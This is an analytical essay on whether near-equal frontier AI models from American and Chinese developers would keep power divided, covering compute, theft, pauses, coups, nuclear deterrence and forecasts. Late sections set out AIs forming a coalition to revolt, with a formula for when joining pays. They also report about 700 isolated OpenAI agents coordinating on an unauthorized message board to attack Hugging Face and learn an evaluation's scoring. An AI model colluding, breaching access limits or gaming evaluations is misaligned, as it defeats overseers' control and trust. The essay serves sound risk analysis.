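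The United States has far more computing power than China. In March 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in a dataset of AI supercomputers and China had about 15 per cent, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Companies owned about 80 per cent of the computing power in the dataset. The largest system, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, so the national shares are rough, and both countries have built a great deal since.

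A fivefold compute advantage gives a lead of only about seven months if effective compute grows 14-fold a year and both sides use equally good methods (ln 5/ln 14 = 0.61 years). That equals the average Chinese lag that Epoch AI measured from 2023 to 2025, although the agreement is partly luck, because the national shares of compute needn't match those of individual companies. A leader would need 14 times the follower's compute to get a one-year lead from compute alone, and 196 times as much to get a two-year lead.

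The record since 2022 partly supports critics of the controls. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported that some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead when the controls began. Chow wrote that after K3 and a new Alibaba model came out in July 2026, the lead had "seemingly" shrunk to weeks, but this is too strong because K3 was about five months behind on the ECI. (Alibaba owns the newspaper, as the article discloses.) The lead has still shrunk over the long term. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, reported that Chinese developers were still moving to much larger models despite American restrictions, helped by lower costs and eager investors.

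However, the Chinese lag stopped shrinking after 2024. The Decoder reported that CAISI's May 2026 results for DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a widening gap between the two countries' models. The controls didn't keep Chinese developers from coming within about half a year of the frontier, but they may be one reason those developers have come no closer. Amodei's forecast concerned a later stage that needs millions of chips, so the record up to 2026 can't refute it.

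Money limits followers too. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to CAISI. Amodei expected a single model of the kind he described to cost more than that.

Chips also determine how many copies of a finished model a country can run. For this reason, scaling01 thought the usual measures understate the American advantage, especially in a war. But Chinese models can be very cheap to use. When UK AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both always solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. In another pair, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. These are list prices, which may include large profits or losses, so the difference in computation is probably smaller. Still, a country with a fifth of the leader's chips might run as many copies of a slightly weaker model as the leader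 runs of its own.

### Secrecy and theft

Leading developers publish less than they used to. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware or training method. Secrecy about methods did little to protect OpenAI's lead with o1, partly because rivals could see from the release that the approach worked. They would not get that evidence from an unannounced model.

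Theft undermines secrecy because followers can steal a model that hasn't been publicly released. Anyone who has a model's weights (its parameters) and enough chips can run it without repeating the training. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which would take about two and a half days to copy at 100 megabits per second and more than eight months at 1 megabit per second. A company can therefore make theft slower and easier to notice by limiting how much data leaves the servers that hold its weights. It can also reduce the number of employees with access.

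*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, describes five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. According to the report, AI companies could not yet reach that level and would probably need government help to do so. A small group of unauthorized users reportedly managed to use Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, though they did not get its weights. According to Mills, unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Companies that struggle to contain their own models may also find it hard to keep out professional spies.

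Stealing the leader's model cuts a follower's lag to the age of that model. The lag then grows again unless the follower can improve the model as fast as the leader can, which takes chips and skilled researchers. Repeated thefts could keep a follower close for much longer.

### Pauses and merged projects

A leader may choose to give up part of its lead. If it is *L* months ahead and pauses development for *p* months while its rival continues, its lead falls to *L* − *p*. The lead may shrink by less if the rival learns from the leader's models, because the rival will also slow down when no new ones appear. OpenAI and Anthropic are so close that either one could lose its position within weeks by pausing alone. If the leading American developers all paused together, they could wait roughly five to eight months before the best Chinese models caught up with their public ones, and longer before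 those models caught up with any stronger ones they had not released.

By late 2026, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing limits on AI development. Mills reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. In September, the head of alignment at Anthropic quoted an essay by Amodei and wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed training for a recent model to improve security, and that it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. Some employees feared that executives would put profit first.

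A shared limit's effect on near-parity depends on whether it restricts ability or the speed of progress. Suppose a follower is 7 ECI points behind the leader and both gain 14 points a year. If they agree on a maximum level of ability and the leader is already there, the follower catches up in six months. If they agree instead to halve their speed, the gap stays at 7 points and the lag doubles to a year. A follower would therefore have good reason to prefer a limit on ability.

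Governments could also merge projects. If three developers with equal compute and equally good methods combined their chips, the merged project would gain about five months on outside followers (ln 3/ln 14 = 0.42 years). A Chinese lag of five to eight months would become ten to thirteen. The merger would also remove the leader's two closest competitors, which matters more for the parity argument because it would leave one independent group able to build a frontier model instead of three.

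Researchers at Forethought examined whether Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should merge in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would face no Western rivals, so it might have more time for safety, but it might also alarm China into racing harder. The effect on security was also unclear, because a government could protect one project better, but that project would be a more valuable target. The researchers were more confident that a merger would concentrate power, since no other Western developer could act as a check on the project, and they leaned against it mainly for that reason.

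### The effect of a faster takeoff

Keeping the best models for internal use becomes more attractive as AI does more of the research. Chips that serve customers can't run experiments at the same time, so every sale slows the leader's research somewhat. Stronger models are also more dangerous to release. Withholding the best models is therefore the most likely of these threats to catch-up to accompany a fast takeoff, and the leading companies were already debating it in November 2026.

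Differences in computing power also matter more once chips do work that used to need people. Large data centres usually take a year or more to build, so in a takeoff lasting only a few months, developers would have to rely largely on the chips they already had. Export controls would then affect the result only if governments had imposed them well beforehand.

Faster research makes theft more tempting because each stolen model contains more progress, but the benefit also fades sooner. If research ran 50 times as fast as today, a model stolen a month ago would be behind by about four years of progress at today's pace.

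A developer would find it harder to choose to pause at that speed, because each month of waiting would give up the same 50 months of ordinary progress unless rivals stopped too. Agreements and mergers depend on negotiations between people, which would not become 50 times faster. Governments might want these deals more than ever during a fast takeoff but would have little time to arrange them, so both are more likely before the takeoff begins.

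## Whether near-equal models mean divided power

Suppose near-parity lasts through a takeoff and leaves several developers with superhuman AI systems of about the same quality. Premise 4 of the parity argument is that power would then stay divided. Whether it would depends on things capability tests don't measure, such as who commands the developers, how many copies of a model each can run, and whether their AI systems would act separately.

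### Companies and governments

A pole is an actor strong enough that no other actor can dictate to it. The number of possible poles depends on whether one counts companies or governments, and on how far behind the leader an actor can be and still count.

| | Lag of up to about half a year (August 2026) | Equal on the hardest work (November 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 8 | 2 |
| Countries with at least one such company | 2 | 1 |

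Five of the eight companies were American and three were Chinese. The two in the last column, OpenAI and Anthropic, are both American, so on the stricter standard the United States is ahead even though these two companies are level. Parity between them makes it less likely that one company will dominate the United States, but does nothing to stop the United States from dominating other countries, which depends on the gap between countries.

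In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo called several frontier companies in one country "a monopoly waiting to happen", because the government could nationalize them all. The United States could then go from five poles to one in a day, even if no model's score changed.

American companies already answer to a government that can overrule them. In June 2026, an export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its two best models for everyone. A company like this can check its government at home, for instance by going to court, but it is hardly a separate power in world politics. Forecasters seem to agree. On the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024), 59 forecasters put the chance at 6 per cent in November 2025. The question is narrow, since a company can be powerful without an army.

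A multipolar outcome could also leave most of the world without a say. Kokotajlo pointed out that India would not be much reassured by having a few Chinese developers trail the American leaders. He thought that even with ten frontier companies in ten countries, nobody outside those projects would matter much unless outsiders could see how the AIs were trained and what they were told to do.

### Equal models, unequal numbers

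Capability tests compare individual models, but an actor's power also depends on how many copies it can run. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) tied a state's power to both the capability of its AI and the number of its AI chips.

Suppose actors X and Y have identical models and each copy needs ten chips. The models would tie on every benchmark, but X could run a million AI workers on its 10 million chips, while Y could run 100,000 on its 1 million. Economists measure concentration by summing the squares of firms' shares, and one divided by that sum gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms. X and Y have 10/11 and 1/11 of the AI workers, which works out to only about 1.2 equal-sized actors.

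The value of the extra workers depends on the task. X can search ten times as many programs for security flaws, because each search is a separate job, but it can't negotiate a treaty ten times as fast. A million copies of one model will also tend to make the same mistakes as each other, as different companies' models often do.

Research lies somewhere in between. Kokotajlo guessed that ten times as much compute would make AI research about three times as fast, and that a hundred times as much would make it ten times as fast. Both guesses fit a rule that speed grows with the square root of compute. By that rule, X would do about 3.2 months of research for every month of Y's. If they start level, keep these speeds and don't copy each other, then after six months Y will need another 13 months to reach the level X has reached by then. Equal models therefore don't stay equal for long when one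 developer has much more compute, unless the follower can copy the leader.

A weaker model can also catch up by making more attempts. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 should solve 61 per cent of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 10 per cent chance. If V4 made ten independent attempts at such a task, at least one would succeed 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Where someone can recognize a correct answer, ten times the compute could cancel out a lag of about eight months. In practice, a model's attempts are not independent, and extra attempts don't help on a task it can never solve.

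Differences in computing power affect the forecast for states more than for companies. The United States had about five times China's computing power in the 2025 data on AI supercomputers, so China could not have run as many AI workers even with a model as good as the best American one. China could close part of that gap with models that need less computation per task. The leading American companies are much closer to one another in computing power than any of them is to a small Chinese developer, so a tie between their models is better evidence of their relative power.

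### Christiano and Kokotajlo on companies and states

As progress speeds up, an actor probably needs a lead of fewer months to become dominant. How much it has to grow depends on its starting size. One commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggested as an upper bound that an AI controlling more than half of the world's economic output could probably take over by ordinary military force, without new methods of persuasion or sabotage.

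The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if output elsewhere stayed constant, it would have to triple its own to reach half of the world total. A company with $100 billion in revenue has about a thousandth of world output and would have to grow about a thousandfold to reach the same share. This comparison is crude, because revenue is a poor measure of military strength, but it shows why a major power starts far closer to dominance than a company does.

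Christiano made a similar distinction between states and companies. He agreed that it "wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" in technology and win a war easily, and he expected this to take less time as progress sped up. He was much more doubtful that a company could pull ahead. A company that keeps its inventions to itself has less money to buy chips and other supplies, so competitors that sell theirs should outgrow it. A project with more compute than the rest of the world combined would need a large share of the world's spending, and by then it would look more like a coalition of states than a company.

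Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism that AI had made more effective, along with "some skullduggery", rather than by fighting it. In most versions he imagined, AIs that the company had built or bought had already taken over the company.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Christiano's objection applies to a company that has to outproduce the world, while the company Kokotajlo describes only needs to capture a state that is already strong. If both are right, a company's most likely route to world domination is to capture a government first. Its lead over other companies would matter for capturing the government, and its country's lead over other countries would matter for dominating the world afterward.

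### AI-enabled coups

A coup usually needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the country running, and any of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check by doing their work. It describes three main dangers, and near-parity between developers protects against some more than others.

| Danger | How it could lead to a coup | Protection from near-parity |
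| --- | --- | --- |
| AI loyal to one leader | A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person | None |
| Secret loyalties | Someone builds a hidden allegiance into AI systems that the army or government then uses | Some, because a rival's model could help to find it |
| Exclusive access | A small group has much better AI than anyone else for hacking, strategy or weapons design | Strong, if the defenders can use a rival's model |

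A head of state could carry out the first kind of coup with the second- or third-best model, because the opponents would be people inside the country, not other developers. The rules on who may command military AI therefore matter far more for this danger than model rankings.

Secret loyalties could also work without an army. Kokotajlo gave the example of a chatbot with 100 million American users that quietly promotes its company's favourite candidate. Competitors' products would dilute the effect but might not expose it.

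Near-parity also increases the number of groups able to attempt a coup. Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that a single dominant company would have a 20 per cent chance of capturing its government, and that having rivals cuts each company's chance to 5 per cent. If there are five such companies acting independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Near-parity therefore makes a country safer only if the rivals restrain one another enough to outweigh the larger number of possible plotters.

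### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons could keep power divided even if near-parity ends. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that the stakes of AI competition depend on whether nuclear deterrence survives. Winter-Levy studies the subject at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Lalwani used to direct technology policy at the White House National Security Council.

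Deterrence depends on a secure second strike, meaning enough weapons would survive an attack to destroy the attacker in return. As Rodriguez, their interviewer, summarized the argument, a state with a massive lead in AI still could not fully impose its will on a rival that could retaliate this way. But if AI undermined the second strike, the leader could dominate everyone.

An attacker would need to be extremely reliable. If it had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 hidden missiles, and the chances were independent, it would destroy them all only 37 per cent of the time. With a 99.9 per cent chance for each, it would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. But the chances might not be independent, because a new way to find submarines could expose a whole fleet at once. Missile defences might also stop the few weapons that survived.

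*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how this might happen. A government that automates military research could jump years or even centuries ahead of its rivals, but the advantage would be decisive only if it overcame the strongest nuclear deterrents they could build. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published in June 2026, describes this as realistic. By the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build, and states with weaker AI would struggle to produce countermeasures in time.

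That danger depends on a large gap between the states. If two states have similar AI and similar factories, cheaper hardware also gives the defender more decoys and mobile launchers. Near-parity and nuclear deterrence therefore support each other, and premise 4 is most plausible for states that have both. Military strength depends on factories as well as models, which is another reason not to infer it from a leaderboard.

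Nine states have nuclear weapons, but only the United States and China have AI developers of their own near the frontier. Russia can remain a pole without a good AI model as long as deterrence holds. Countries without nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies lack that protection. A nuclear arsenal also wouldn't stop a coup at home, or prevent a leader in AI from gradually gaining influence through trade and hacking that never seem worth a nuclear war.

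### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed another way for states to restrain a leader, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They argued that no major power would let a rival approach superintelligence unchallenged, because the winner might build weapons that cancelled out nuclear deterrence. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, first through covert interference, then open cyberattacks, and finally physical attacks on data centres. If both sides believed the threats, neither would try to dominate.

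The plan relies on AI projects being easy to damage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) pointed out that large data centres are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat, that most AI companies have lax security, and that a few states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They compared the plan to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, because in both cases the attack comes before the rival has the weapon.

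Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that the United States and China are probably only months apart, so neither may be able to gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a state whose AI took over all AI research could turn those months into an overwhelming advantage. If they are right, near-parity alone won't keep power divided, and the threat of sabotage would have to. But if such a short lead can't become decisive, states have much less reason to risk sabotage.

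Critics also questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues argued that a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Let *V* be the value of winning the race, *p* the chance that sabotage succeeds, *H* the extra harm from an attack, and *W* the value of what a state can still do if it gives up the race. Racing pays when

(1 − *p*)*V* − *pH* > *W*.

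If *H* and *W* are both zero, racing is worthwhile whenever sabotage might fail, as the critics argue. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in effect that *W* need not be zero, because rivals could threaten to sabotage only work that uses the most dangerous methods, above all fully automated AI research, and tolerate safer development. With *V* at 100, *W* at 30 and no extra harm, the threat would deter a state if sabotage had more than a 70 per cent chance of success. Extra harm would lower that threshold, while better defences would make it harder to reach.

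*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI could help projects resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. The security measures that stop a follower from stealing a leader's model could have this effect because they also keep out saboteurs.

The plan could also fail if AI advances too quickly. David Abecassis argued that automated research might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja preferred projections of months to years, and thought inspections could allow states to agree on earlier warning signs.

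Near-parity makes sabotage more tempting because one attack can change who is ahead. If the leader is six months ahead and an attack delays it by nine months, the attacker takes a three-month lead, and the former leader then has the same reason to strike back. If the leader were two years ahead, the same attack would only shorten its lead to 15 months.

Kokotajlo's proposed treaty, Plan A, would deliberately build this vulnerability into new data centres by giving them off switches that either the United States or China could use if the agreement broke down. As a cruder alternative, the United States could put its new data centres in Mongolia and China could put its own in Canada, where the other side could quickly seize them. Both countries would also publish their AI research, which would help other developers catch up. Near-parity would then result from an agreement to divide power instead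 of causing the division. According to the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo and his co-authors had raised their estimate of Plan A's chances from 15 to 18 per cent after the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Cooperation among similar AIs

So far the argument has rested on the assumption that each AI system serves its developer or government. If the systems pursued goals of their own, several near-equal models might join forces against people. In the comments on his review, Kokotajlo described a scenario in which powerful AI systems decide that the time has come to defect, form a coalition and carry out a coup or revolution. In *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese AIs make a bargain of this kind and create a joint successor, so people would face a single opponent even though earlier rankings would have shown two rivals.

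Similar mistakes don't imply a shared plan. To cooperate in a revolt, AIs would need goals that a revolt served, a way to communicate, and confidence that the others would join. Suppose that an AI gains *S* if a revolt succeeds and loses *F* if it rebels and the others don't. It should join only if the chance *q* that all the others join satisfies

*q* > *F*/(*S* + *F*).

If failure would be nine times as bad for an AI as success would be good, *q* must exceed 90 per cent for rebellion to be worthwhile. Suppose there are four AIs, and each thinks every other one has an independent 90 per cent chance of joining. Then *q*, the chance that all three others join, is only 0.9³, or 73 per cent, so none should rebel. If the four are so alike that they will all decide the same way, *q* is close to 1 and all of them might rebel. Similarity can therefore remove the safety that comes from having several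 separate AIs.

The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 shows that AI agents can coordinate without permission. METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how an evaluation was scored, not to revolt. Because all the agents belonged to one company, the case is good evidence that one developer's agents can act together, but much weaker evidence about whether Claude would conspire with GPT.

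Models from different developers might have conflicting goals, and a weaker AI could gain more by warning people than by joining a coalition led by a stronger one. People could encourage such warnings by having one developer's model monitor another's. Today's models share errors, which makes this monitoring less reliable. Near-parity gives people a choice of monitors, but people would be safer if those monitors were less alike.

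If AIs agree to divide the world's resources under rules that all of them must obey, the result is multipolar among the AIs but could also be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. People might have no power in it.

### Published forecasts

Few people have published probabilities for unipolar and multipolar outcomes, and their questions differ.

| Forecast | Date | Unipolar | Multipolar | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
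| Metaculus, 54 forecasters | October 2024 | 50% | 50% | Transformative AI leads to a singleton or a multipolar world |
| Metaculus, 59 forecasters | November 2025 | 33% | 67% | Same question |
| Manifold, play-money market | December 2025 | 64% | Not stated | One superintelligence stays alone long enough to exceed any single government |
| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | Undated, after *AI 2027* | About 17% | About 25% | Concerns states; about 58% for existential catastrophe |

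The multipolar figures in Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) are what remains after subtracting the chance of a singleton. Forecasters disagreed widely in 2024, with a range of 17 to 74 per cent. The fall to 33 per cent came in a year when DeepSeek-R1 appeared and several American companies caught up with OpenAI. Near-parity may have changed some minds, but with so few forecasters, a handful of new or revised predictions could also explain much of the change.

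The Manifold market *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* had little trading, and its creator decides the result by personal judgement. The market also requires less power than world domination would, because an AI could be stronger than any single government and still lose to several of them.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* estimates a two-thirds chance that the leading project attempts a unipolar outcome, and a one-quarter chance that it avoids catastrophe if it does. The paper gives a one-third chance that the project attempts a multipolar outcome, with a three-quarters chance of avoiding catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a 1/6 chance of a unipolar outcome and a 1/4 chance of a multipolar one, which leaves a 7/12 chance of catastrophe.

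Excluding catastrophe, the multipolar share is 60 per cent, but this depends on the assumption that racing is very dangerous. If a unipolar attempt had a one-half chance of avoiding catastrophe, the probability of a unipolar outcome would rise to one-third, higher than that of a multipolar one. Most of the catastrophes in the forecast are AI takeovers, and if every one left a single AI in charge, the unipolar total would be about 75 per cent.

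The forecast also defines "multipolar" broadly. It includes a world in which the nuclear powers build one superintelligence together, and one in which a state gains a decisive strategic advantage and gives it up. Neither outcome depends on near-parity between separate models, and Bostrom would probably call the first a singleton.

### How much near-parity should change a forecast

Someone who expects a unipolar outcome can also expect near-parity before it. Growth that feeds on itself can leave rivals close together until shortly before one pulls away. A government could also merge near-equal companies, and an actor with more chips could get ahead of a rival that has the same model.

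Bayes' rule shows how far such evidence should move a forecast. Let *M* stand for a multipolar outcome, *U* for a unipolar one, and *E* for near-parity before takeoff. Then

odds of *M* after seeing *E* = odds of *M* before × P(*E* given *M*)/P(*E* given *U*).

Suppose both outcomes seem equally likely at first, so the odds of a multipolar outcome are 1. If near-parity has a 90 per cent chance of appearing before a multipolar outcome and a 60 per cent chance of appearing before a unipolar one, observing it multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the probability of a multipolar outcome from 50 to 60 per cent. The next table shows the results for different starting points and different chances of seeing near-parity before a unipolar outcome.

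| P(*E* given *U*) | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 60% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 75% | 92% |

The last row fits Yudkowsky's position in 2008. He expected improvements to stay mostly inside the system that made them, which made several near-equal leaders unlikely. Near-parity is stronger evidence against that view than against Bostrom's, in which rivals can be close until one of them finishes its takeoff.

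Four leaderboards that show the same companies close together are mostly one observation repeated, so the factor of 1.5 should not be applied again for each one. Applying it four times would raise the probability from 50 to about 84 per cent, which would be right only if the four observations were independent.

A better test would be whether the lag grows or shrinks once AI does most of the research at the leading companies. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the leader's advantage will then keep growing until it is decisive. If followers speed up as well, their lag in months should instead shrink roughly in proportion to the faster pace.

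Suppose that research runs at five times today's speed and a follower's lag falls from six months to about five weeks. If this has a 60 per cent chance of happening when the eventual outcome is multipolar and a 10 per cent chance when it is unipolar, seeing it would raise the probability of a multipolar outcome from 60 to 90 per cent. Seeing the lag stay at six months or grow would lower the probability to 40 per cent. The smaller speed-up of 2024 gives a slight reason to doubt that the lag would shrink, because the Chinese lag in months didn't shrink then, but AI was not yet doing much of the research.

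The test would work only if it included unreleased models. Evaluators would need access to several companies at about the same time, including at least one in China, whereas METR's study covered only Anthropic. They would also need to record how much compute each company had for running its models, because even a five-week lag would be poor evidence of divided power if the leader could run ten times as many copies as its rivals.
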